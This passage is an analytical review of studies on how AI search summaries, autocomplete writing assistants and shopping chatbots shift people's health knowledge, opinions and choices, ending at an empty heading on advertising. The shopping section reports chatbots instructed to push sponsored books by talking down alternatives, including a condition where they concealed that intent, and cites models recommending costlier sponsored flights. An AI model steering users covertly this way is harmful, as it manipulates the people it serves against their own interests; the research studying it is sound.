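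A health summary can harm people without changing their views on public questions. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reported that specialists considered this the opposite of standard advice and thought it could increase patients' risk of dying. Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought their results were normal.

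Google described its summaries as "helpful" and "reliable". After the investigation, it removed them for two of the liver queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither query returned a summary any more. Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals, but that it works on broad improvements and takes action when summaries lack context. Slightly reworded versions of the queries could still bring up a summary, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. If Google fixes the published examples one by one, an auditor who repeats those queries will find an improvement that most patients don't get.

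The Guardian's examples show that dangerous answers reached the results page, but they don't give an error rate, since reporters were looking for bad answers. Hu and colleagues audited 1,508 queries and found that summaries appeared for 84 per cent of them. For 322 of the queries, Google also displayed a featured snippet, and the two answers were inconsistent in 32 per cent of those cases, or about 104 pairs. The audit doesn't give an error rate either.

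Few of these conflicts were direct contradictions, such as one answer calling a food safe and the other calling it unsafe. These made up only 1.8 per cent of the pairs, or about six. Another 18.7 per cent gave different numbers, for instance for how long baby acne lasts. The remaining 11.8 per cent differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or whether a condition applied. But even a rare contradiction can matter. One concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria, bacteria that can cause a miscarriage.

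The coders did not judge which answer was right, so the summary could have been wrong in all 104 pairs or in none. A snippet and summary that made the same mistake could also have counted as consistent. To calculate an error rate, someone with medical training would have to score each answer against current guidance, ideally without knowing which one AI had written.

Google highlights part of most summaries. When Hu and colleagues compared only the highlighted text, the inconsistency rate rose to 41 per cent. People who read only the highlighted text may therefore get worse information than those who read the whole answer, perhaps because conditions and exceptions tend to come later.

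Only 11 per cent of the summaries advised readers to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues treat this as a serious gap, but they admit there is no agreed standard for which questions need that advice. For example, a parent who asks when babies start to smile probably doesn't need to call a doctor.

The audit found no statistically significant link between the tone of a question and the tone of the answer. A pattern at least this strong would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if there were no link, so a modest tendency to follow the wording is still possible. The result is mildly reassuring for the woman with the sore knee, who might have typed "why running ruins your knees". Results could differ for subjects with less medical agreement.

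Other auditors have looked only at the sources that AI summaries cite. TechSpot reports that SE Ranking, a search-optimisation company, examined 50,807 German health searches from Berlin. YouTube was the most cited site, with 4.43 per cent of citations. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* reports that academic journals and government health institutions together accounted for about 1 per cent of citations. Google replied that 96 per cent of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, according to Particle.news' *Study says YouTube leads sources in Google’s AI health summaries*.

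Google has a point, since counting by website treats a hospital's video and an influencer's video as the same source. But 25 videos are a small part of what the summaries cited, and the most popular videos may be better than the rest. The low figure for journals and government sites is more worrying than YouTube's first place, though it doesn't directly measure whether the summaries were correct.

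### From an error rate to a change in opinion

The error rate an audit reports depends on which questions the auditors choose. Suppose a product gets 2 per cent of easy questions wrong and 30 per cent of hard ones. Auditors who divide their list equally between the two would report an error rate of 16 per cent. But if 95 per cent of users' questions are easy, users would get a wrong answer only 3.4 per cent of the time. An audit could also understate the error rate, because auditors who choose well-formed questions may miss the muddled ones that people type when they are worried.

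Audits that score only the AI answer also can't show whether Google has made searchers' information worse, because they don't compare the answer with what people would have read instead. In Hu and colleagues' audit, 17 per cent of the summaries' citations to the most common sites went to sources of low credibility, such as shops and social media, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary links. A summary with some mistakes could still leave a reader better informed than the links would have, if she would have believed whatever she clicked.

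Many errors in search summaries go unread. About 180 of every 1,000 searches would return a summary at the rate Pew found in 2025. Suppose 10 per cent of these summaries contain a serious error, 30 per cent of people read the summary properly and half of those believe it. Then 18 searches would show an error, about five people would read it properly and fewer than three would believe it. Three in 1,000 would still be a great many people at Google's scale, and a single error could do enormous harm to a cancer patient.

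For public opinion, the direction of the errors matters more than how many there are. Suppose each answer pushes its readers a little towards one side of an issue. Part of the push is a slant, which is the same in every answer, and the rest is scattered error, which is as likely to point one way as the other. Averaged over many answers, the push is roughly:

average push = slant ± (typical scattered error ÷ √number of independent answers)

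If scattered errors typically push readers by 2 points, most of them cancel out over 400 independent answers, and together they usually shift the average by only about 0.1 points. A consistent slant of 0.2 points, a tenth the size of the typical error, doesn't cancel out, so it shifts the average about twice as far as the scattered errors do. Over 10,000 answers, it would shift the average about ten times as far as they do. A product that is often wrong in no particular direction could therefore affect an election less than one that is nearly always accurate but leans slightly toward one side.

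The formula counts independent answers, not readers. Thousands of people who look up the same ballot measure on the same evening may see much the same summary, so a single mistake in it would push them all in the same direction and could affect the vote on that measure as a slant would.

Errors in health advice and voting instructions can harm individuals, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one patient wrongly avoids a treatment and another wrongly takes it, both may be harmed. A voter who turns up on the wrong day because of a summary may lose her chance to vote, even if a voter for the other party makes the same mistake and the election result is unchanged. Counting errors is therefore a reasonable way to assess these answers, provided auditors also record how serious each error is.

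To estimate an effect on opinion, auditors would need to score the direction and size of the slant in each answer. The Dutch authority came close to this for chatbots. The two parties the chatbots favoured are on opposite sides of the political spectrum, so the chatbots' advice could have drawn votes from the centre without moving the average voter much to the left or right. Aral and colleagues' finding about right-leaning sources in search summaries concerns the websites cited, not the summaries' text. Experiments are needed to test whether a one-sided health summary changes readers' views.

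A summary can also favor one side without containing an error. On a proposed rent cap, it might open with three true facts about landlords selling their properties and mention the tenants who would save money only in the last line, which many people won't reach. Auditors who checked each claim against its source would rate the summary as fully accurate.

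## Experiments with mock search pages

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a mock Google results page to test whether a one-sided summary changes minds. (This is not the Xu team that checked AI Overviews against their cited pages.) In April 2025 the researchers recruited 2,004 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample reflected the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

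### A one-sided summary among balanced links

Each participant saw a single page on one of four subjects: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. A query such as "what should i know about raw milk?" was already in the search box. Twelve results appeared below it in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Each result had a headline, a sentence or two of text and a made-up web address, but participants could not click on it.

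About a fifth of the participants, the control group, saw only these results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, headed "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the 12 results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The benefits version included the claim that drinking raw milk in childhood may protect against asthma. The harms version listed E. coli, kidney failure and paralysis. According to Xu and colleagues, neither version added information that the control page lacked, so the summary changed only the emphasis.

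Participants then rated the practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise). The researchers averaged these ratings into an attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to do it themselves and whether they supported a policy on it. The table shows how far each summary moved the average from the control group's, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
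|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 (0.25) | −0.398 (−0.27) |
| Intention to do it | +0.146 (0.09), not significant | −0.347 (−0.21) |
| Policy | +0.063 (0.04), not significant | −0.340 (−0.23) |

The control group's average attitude was 3.43, just below the midpoint of the scale. A benefit summary moved the average to the favourable side, and its typical reader was more favourable than about 60 per cent of the control group. Average attitudes differed by 0.77 points between readers of the two summaries, or about half a standard deviation, which is the relevant figure for the concern that a search engine could lean either way on the same evidence.

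The policy scores are harder to interpret. The paper describes them as support for restrictions, but if that were right, reading about harms would have made people less willing to restrict raw milk. The researchers probably reversed the scale, so that a lower score means more support for restrictions.

According to the paper's abstract, the summaries changed all three outcomes. This conclusion comes from a joint test of whether at least one of the two summaries differed from the control page. When each was compared with the control separately, the benefit summaries changed what people thought of raw milk and the other subjects, but only the harm summaries detectably changed what people intended to do and which laws they wanted. The plan that Xu and colleagues registered before collecting data included these separate comparisons, and they adopted the joint test later.

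The harm summaries had larger estimated effects than the favorable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant on any outcome, so the results don't show that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

The experiment also does not show that AI authorship mattered. A paragraph by a human editor in the same place might have had as large an effect, since it would also have repeated one side's claims and given them more space. This hardly matters for estimating the effect of search summaries, because people see the text, the label and the position together.

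### Familiarity with the subject and trust in AI

In Zaller's model, less informed people accept more of what they read because they can't tell what to resist. Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how familiar they were with the health effects of their subject.

The prediction held for benefit summaries. Each extra point of familiarity reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.19 and the effect on intentions by 0.20. At that rate, the average effect on attitudes would disappear about two points above average familiarity. For harm summaries, familiarity made no significant difference. The intentions of more familiar people appeared to shift more, but a pattern that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten.

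So the idea that less informed people change their views more fits only half of the experiment's results. Perhaps people who know these subjects have learned reasons to doubt claims about the benefits of raw milk, but have no ready reply to a warning about kidney failure. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also measured familiarity with one subject, whereas Zaller meant general attention to public affairs.

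The results for trust in AI were also uneven. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by benefit summaries in their attitudes and intentions, and by harm summaries in their intentions and policy views, but trust made no significant difference to the effect of harm summaries on attitudes. Across both traits, the paper reports 24 tests of whether a trait changed an effect, 12 of them about the summary's position on the page. Six of the 24 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and none of the six concerned position.

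Participants gave both ratings after seeing the page, because the researchers didn't want to draw attention to the subject beforehand. Someone who has just read 100 confident words about fluoride may feel more familiar with it, so the summary could have altered the trait that was supposed to explain its effect. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search pages and AI-generated podcasts, instead measured attitudes both before and after. Asking twice shows who changed their minds, but it also lets participants know what the study is about. The late ratings don't undermine the main result on attitudes, because adjusting for them barely changed it. The unadjusted averages differ from the control group's by 0.38 points in each direction.

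A newer experiment had a similar result for familiarity but a different one for trust. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint, found that slanted AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, strongly affected opinions. People who had already come across the system were less susceptible. Prior trust in AI also made people less susceptible, while the "machine heuristic", a general belief that machines are more accurate and objective than people, made them more so. On a web page for what seems to be the same experiment, Syracuse University asks participants to chat with an assistant for three to five exchanges. Trust may have a different effect when people question the AI themselves, or the two studies may have measured different kinds of trust.

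Familiarity could also change the size of the effect in real searches, because Xu's team assigned topics at random, while real searchers choose their own. If people who look up raw milk are one point more familiar with it than the average participant, a benefit summary would move them by about 0.19 points instead of 0.375. If they look it up because they are one point less familiar with it than average, the summary would move them by about 0.57 points.

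### People who skipped the summary

Of the 1,608 participants whose page had a summary, 1,214 (76 per cent) said afterwards that they had noticed and read it. The figure was slightly higher for summaries at the top of the page (78 per cent) than for those in the middle (73 per cent), but the differences between groups were not significant.

Xu and colleagues were right to keep the other 394 people in the average, because a group made up only of readers would no longer have matched the control group. The 0.375 points is therefore the effect of putting a benefit summary on the page, whether or not people read it. The probability of reading in the population formula was about 0.76 in this experiment, so multiplying 0.375 by a real-world reading rate would count some of the skipping twice.

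To avoid this, one can first work out the effect on readers and then apply an ordinary reading rate:

effect on readers = 0.375 ÷ 0.755 = about 0.50 points

This assumes that the other 394 people were unaffected. At the 39 per cent reading rate estimated from Morning Consult's survey, the average effect among people shown a benefit summary would be 0.19 points. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average would be 0.05 points.

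But some of the 394 probably did take in the text. The "AI Overview" label was small. One participant wrote to the researchers to correct a "no" answer to the question about an AI summary, explaining that they had been concentrating on other parts of the page. People who failed to recognise a summary still spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, compared with 101 seconds for those who recognised it.

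The researchers also repeated their analysis without the 387 people who had misreported whether their page had a summary, some of whom were in the control group. The summaries then explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes, up only slightly from 5.2 per cent. If the text had not affected the people who missed the label, removing them should have raised this share considerably more. The effect on a reader is therefore probably between 0.375 and 0.50 points.

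The paper reports no significant difference in reading time when the five groups are compared with one another, and takes this to mean that everyone paid similar attention. But the four summary groups together averaged 99 seconds on the page, against 86 in the control group, and a rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. People seem to have spent some extra time reading the summary.

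### Coming first

A summary at the top of the page had a larger effect on attitudes than one in the middle, but not on intentions or policy views. In the unadjusted averages, harm summaries lowered attitudes by 0.51 points at the top and 0.26 in the middle. Benefit summaries raised them by 0.46 at the top and 0.31 in the middle, but this difference was not significant by itself. These results suggest that Google's summaries would lose some influence but keep much of it if Google moved them below the first few links.

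Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, controlled the order more strictly. They asked 278 Americans to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. Participants read Amazon's product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features.

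The study estimated that an AI summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. The order had little effect on how much the reviews influenced participants. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. They also ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their attitudes more.

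A negative summary in first place had by far the largest effect, about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a positive one. This may be partly because the seller's product description had probably left people fairly positive already, with little room to go higher.

In this experiment, reviews could overturn a first impression because every participant was given them to read. Many searchers stop after the summary, so on a real results page they may never read the source that might have changed their minds.

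Experiments on the order of search results are older than AI summaries. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson described the "search engine manipulation effect", in which results ranked to favour one candidate shift the preferences of undecided voters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, puts the shift among undecided participants at up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups. This figure is the percentage increase in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate, not the share of people who changed their minds, so a rise from 50 to 90 voters in 100 would count as 80 per cent. On the same measure, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, like the one in the raw-milk experiment, would be a shift of about 20 per cent, from 50 people in 100 to 60.

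The replication also cites an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, in which the 8.6 per cent who noticed that the rankings were biased moved further towards the favoured candidate than the other participants did. This gives some reason to doubt that warning labels would help. However, people who notice a bias have usually looked at more of the page, so closer reading may explain the larger shift.

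*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, by Epstein and colleagues in 2022, comes closer to AI summaries. It covers three experiments with undecided voters, two using answer boxes above search results and one using a simulation of Amazon's Alexa. The first measured how much a biased answer box adds to the effect of search results that share its bias. On the raw-milk page, by contrast, half of the links that took a side contradicted the summary. If the whole page shares one slant, users see nothing on it that contradicts the summary, so the effect should be larger than that of a slanted summary alone.

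### Typing a query and opening results

Xu and colleagues mention a follow-up experiment with clickable results, which was under review when they wrote. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could both click on results and write their own queries. Each of the 261 participants had to answer one medical question: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (stretching the spine) helps with lower back pain. The correct answers, which are no, yes and no, came from reviews of the medical evidence by Cochrane, a research network.

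One group of participants saw ten ordinary links. Another saw the same kind of page with an AI summary on top, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer to a medical question. Of the participants who saw only links, 65.9 per cent answered correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent of those who also saw the false summary. The group with the false summary was just as confident as the group with only links.

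The summary made people less likely to look further. Of those who had one, 64 per cent opened at least one result, compared with 85 per cent of the group with only links. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those who didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely both to click and to be right.

A third group had the false summary and a chatbot that coached them to check sources without telling them the answer. They were right 52.2 per cent of the time, too close to the summary group's score to show that the coaching helped. Most of them talked to the chatbot first, for about three minutes on average, and only 42 per cent opened any search result.

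Because participants could click through to better information, this is stronger evidence that people rely on summaries than an experiment with a static page. But most participants knew little about the facts tested, and copying a yes or no answer is easier than changing one's view of raw milk. The links also gave the summary little competition, since search results with only a "yes" answer were twice as common as those with only a "no". They may often have seemed to support the false "yes" on antioxidants and traction.

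Real summaries also link to their sources, unlike the sample page in the raw-milk experiment. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral tested the effect of such links on a representative sample of Americans. Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised their trust in it. Greater trust may not change people's opinions, but if it makes summaries more persuasive, a mock summary without citations could understate the effect of a real one. Few readers would discover that a citation was false, since Chapekis and colleagues found that people very rarely open the cited sources.

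Interview findings are more reassuring. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, participants looked up health questions while describing their thoughts aloud. Five said they skipped the AI Overview, one because it was "the Google AI" that had recommended eating rocks. Most of those who read it had doubts, and no participant reported ending a search there. In Pew's browsing logs, by contrast, people ended their session after about a quarter of visits to pages with a summary. People are probably more careful when an interviewer is listening than when they search alone.

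### What a mock page leaves out

The mock results page tests unchosen exposure better than most persuasion experiments do. The summary appears without a request, among sources that argue both sides, and participants can ignore it. Because it also reaches people who would never have looked up raw milk, the page is a good model for content in a feed or an advertisement, but a less exact one for search.

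The most important thing missing from these experiments is the user's own query. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how narrow searches limit what people learn. Asking users to correct for the narrowness themselves did little, but making the search engine or chatbot return broader results encouraged them to revise their beliefs. Conversational search may add to the problem. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, studied how it affects the diversity of information people look for, and Xu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that an opinionated model can reinforce users' views and worsen their biases.

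A woman who already likes raw milk might type "raw milk benefits" and get a summary that agrees with her. The summary can't make her view much more favorable, so the average effect in real searches could be smaller than in the experiment. But it could make her harder to persuade later, which an experiment that assigns the slant at random doesn't capture. How often people get summaries that agree with them depends on whether summaries follow the wording of queries, and Hu and colleagues found no clear sign that they do for questions about pregnancy and babies.

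Made-up web addresses such as "factcenter" and "datapoint" made the 12 results seem about equally reliable. On a real page, a warning about raw milk might come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a claim about its benefits might come from a farm shop. Hiding these names was a reasonable way to keep them from influencing the results, but it also made the warnings shown with a summary of benefits less convincing than they would be on Google.

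The summaries were also as one-sided as the researchers could make them. Another experiment tested milder slants by comparing AI summaries of two historical events with the Wikipedia entries on them. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, summaries written without instructions to take a side still led readers to express more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did. The difference was slight, from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal. The sample was 1,912 people, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Wikipedia is a useful comparison because many readers would otherwise have gone there, but this experiment didn't place the text on a search page with competing links. Together with the raw-milk results, it suggests that an ordinary summary has a smaller effect than a deliberately slanted one, but still a measurable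 effect when people read it.

Participants in the raw-milk experiment had no reason to hurry. They spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average, with no links to click and questions to answer afterwards. The lack of links is a smaller problem than it may seem, because summaries also reduce clicking in real searches. Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* describes a field experiment in which they reduced it by about 40 per cent. The unhurried reading is a more serious problem, so the effect needs to be rescaled to an ordinary reading rate.

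Each participant also saw only one page, once. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce increasingly large shifts. That could happen to someone who follows an election through search for several weeks, but it is less likely with views on raw milk, which most people look up once or twice, if ever.

Finally, participants answered the questions immediately after reading. Coppock's survey experiments give some reason to expect that part of the change would last. Prolific lets researchers invite the same people back, so a second survey a week or a month later would have been fairly cheap. The main difficulty would be detecting a smaller effect. If half of the effect faded, the estimate of 0.19 points at an ordinary reading rate would fall to about 0.1, which is probably too small to detect with 400 people in each group.

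## Experiments with writing assistants, shopping assistants and advertisements

In the raw-milk experiment, about a quarter of the people shown a summary said they had not noticed or read it. A suggestion in a writing tool is harder to miss because it appears at the cursor while the user is deciding what to type. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slanted suggestions change what people write and what they think afterwards.

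### Slanted suggestions at the cursor

The researchers recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific. Each read a post on an imitation of Reddit that asked whether social media is good for society, and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When participants paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

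People with the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Convenience probably explains some of this, since paid participants can finish sooner by pressing tab to accept suggestions. The slant was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall).

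In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the supportive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way (d = 0.19). The control group had no assistant, so both figures combine the effect of the slant with the effect of using an assistant. Comparing the two slanted groups avoids this problem, because both used an assistant. They differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly less than the readers of the two raw-milk summaries did.

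Few participants noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those whose own view matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it opposed. The researchers had to estimate these views by asking participants afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and the recollections had shifted towards the assistant's side.

Participants could refuse every suggestion, and about one in four did, but it was harder to avoid reading them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, and one described typing fast so that it would not "throw ideas at me". They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Sessions averaged a little over four minutes, with suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds. The control group's natural pauses would have triggered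 suggestions for only 72 seconds, so writers seem to have spent at least 37 extra seconds reading suggestions and deciding whether to use them. The attention discount is therefore probably small for someone who writes with such a tool switched on.

### Other subjects, and warnings that failed

Four of the five researchers behind the 2023 experiment later joined a larger project led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the project's two experiments.

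In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, that would be a d of just under 0.4, nearly twice the 2023 effect. The list had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the text, but their opinions also shifted.

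The other experiment had 1,097 participants, who each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some subjects and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories of them. Participants with the assistant moved towards its position, while the others' opinions didn't change.

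Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure detectably reduced the shift.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News likens it to the small print saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which people may have learned to ignore. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. If the warning was that plain, the result is more worrying, though it still doesn't prove that warnings are useless. If the researchers split participants evenly among four groups, each had about 270 people, enough to detect a warning that eliminated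 the shift but probably not one that reduced it by a quarter. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments in which warnings about AI did make language models less persuasive. The results may differ because people can recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade them, whereas an autocomplete suggestion looks like help with typing.

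### Do people adopt views they helped to write?

Williams-Ceci suspected from the outset that the writing did the persuading. Older psychology experiments had shown that changing what people write about an issue can change what they think about it. She offers three explanations:

- Cognitive dissonance: people find it uncomfortable to have written one thing and believe another, so they adjust the belief they report.
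- Self-perception: people without a firm opinion work out what they think from what they have just written.
- Biased scanning: writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey begins.

Biased scanning is close to Zaller's account, in which people answer from whichever considerations come to mind most easily. If biased scanning explains the shift, the shift is more likely to fade than under the other explanations. Neither team measured whether it lasted for weeks.

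The best evidence that writing matters is that the list had a weaker effect, because people who read it had the AI's arguments without the suggestions. But people may have paid more attention to the suggestions, which appeared throughout the writing and continued their own sentences, than to a list they read beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues also found a stronger influence on people who accepted suggestions often, but this is weak evidence by itself because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text.

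Their data do count against one rival explanation, that the assistant gradually persuaded people with good arguments. Participants' posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence and did not favour it more strongly as they went on.

The writing explanation holds that people adopt views they helped to write. Its main difficulty is that the 30 per cent who accepted no suggested text also changed their views. They may have put the AI's ideas into their own words. A participant whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but took up suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because "they weren't wrong". In the logs, the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the essays, even after the researchers accounted for accepted text. Part of that link could run the other way, since the assistant continued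 what people had begun writing. But the supportive and critical assistants, which the researchers assigned at random, also led people to write about different topics. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise found that people's text resembled an AI suggestion in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, in ways that went beyond copying.

Other writers argued against the AI's suggestions. Two of the people interviewed said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to write the opposite. If the self-perception account is right, a writer who spends five sentences rebutting the AI should end up further from its position.

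Researchers could test this by scoring the essays of people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. If only those whose essays leaned towards the AI's view changed their minds, writing would be the more likely cause. If people who argued against that view also moved towards it, reading the suggestions would seem to be enough. A cleaner experiment would show the same suggestions to people copying out an unrelated passage, so that they wrote no opinion of their own. If reading is enough, these experiments are also evidence about search summaries and feeds; otherwise they apply only to writing tools.

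Even a large effect on each writer could have little effect on public opinion. Most people seldom write about fracking, and those who do probably care about it already, so the suggestions, like search results, would mostly reach people already interested in the subject. The researchers also made their assistants as one-sided as they could, while the companies behind most commercial autocomplete systems claim to avoid overtly political content, according to Bhat and colleagues. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true of a close race, but moving half a point on a question about fracking is a much smaller change than switching one's vote.

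Anyone who reads the writer's post is also exposed to the assistant's slant without having used the assistant, and the 500 judges who rated the 2023 posts could see the difference. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions of the writer and her opinions.

### A bookshop with a sponsored chatbot

In a shopping experiment, researchers can record what people choose as well as what they say they think. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. The participants believed they would receive the book they picked. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books shown as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the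 time.

The experiment had five conditions, with about 400 people in each. Those who used a chatbot got one of five current models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were much the same for all the models.

| Condition | How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | First on an ordinary results page, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
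| Chat, placement only | First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with label and briefing | As above, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The chatbot promoted them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who saw no bias scored zero.

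Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The search figure of 22.4 per cent is close enough to 20 that chance could explain the gap. Chance could also explain the difference between search and chat when the chatbot only placed the books. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. If 20 per cent of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot led about half of the others to pick one.

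The models steered people toward sponsored books partly by talking down the alternatives. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, but the models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't show which tactic caused the result. The models rarely fabricated claims, so a fact-check would have missed most of the steering.

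After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with it should have been more likely to take the money. But most people in every condition took the dollar, even though the books' average price was $7.40. They may not have cared much which book they picked, which would have made their choice easy to influence. Salvi and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to expensive purchases.

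The label and briefing reduced the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so disclosure may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to establish. The comparison also spans two rounds of data collection, because the team ran the search, placement and open persuasion conditions in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed ones in February. More than half of the people who were given a warning and a label still chose a sponsored book, so disclosure didn't remove the effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot was describing the books.

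The chatbot was less persuasive when it had to hide its purpose, because it toned down its praise of the sponsored books and described the others more fairly. It was still much more persuasive than simple placement, and only 14.6 per cent of participants reported any bias. A seller who expects customers to react badly to obvious promotion might accept the lower persuasion rate.

This experiment only partly represents unchosen exposure. The researchers assigned the chatbot, and because it was the only way into the catalogue, participants could turn down the books it recommended but couldn't ignore it. However, they also had to tell it what they wanted and read its replies, which is much closer to opening a chatbot on purpose than to scrolling past a summary. The sales pitch was the unchosen part, since they had asked only for a book.

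In a real shop, customers can usually ignore the assistant and use the search box. If one shopper in ten used the assistant and responded as these participants did, the 38.8-point gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page would shrink to about 4 points across all shoppers. That would still be worth a great deal to a seller, but the size of the effect depends largely on how many people use the assistant, which the experiment fixed at 100 per cent.

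Users may also be able to resist by adding a short instruction to their requests. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), earlier researchers found that most of 23 models, when gently nudged by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. The paper then tested several instructions that users could add. The best cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. These results show that an instruction can work, but no shoppers took part, so they don't show whether people would think to add one. In the bookshop experiment, fewer than one in four people facing the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and the rest would have had no reason to add such an instruction.

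### Advertisements in AI answers

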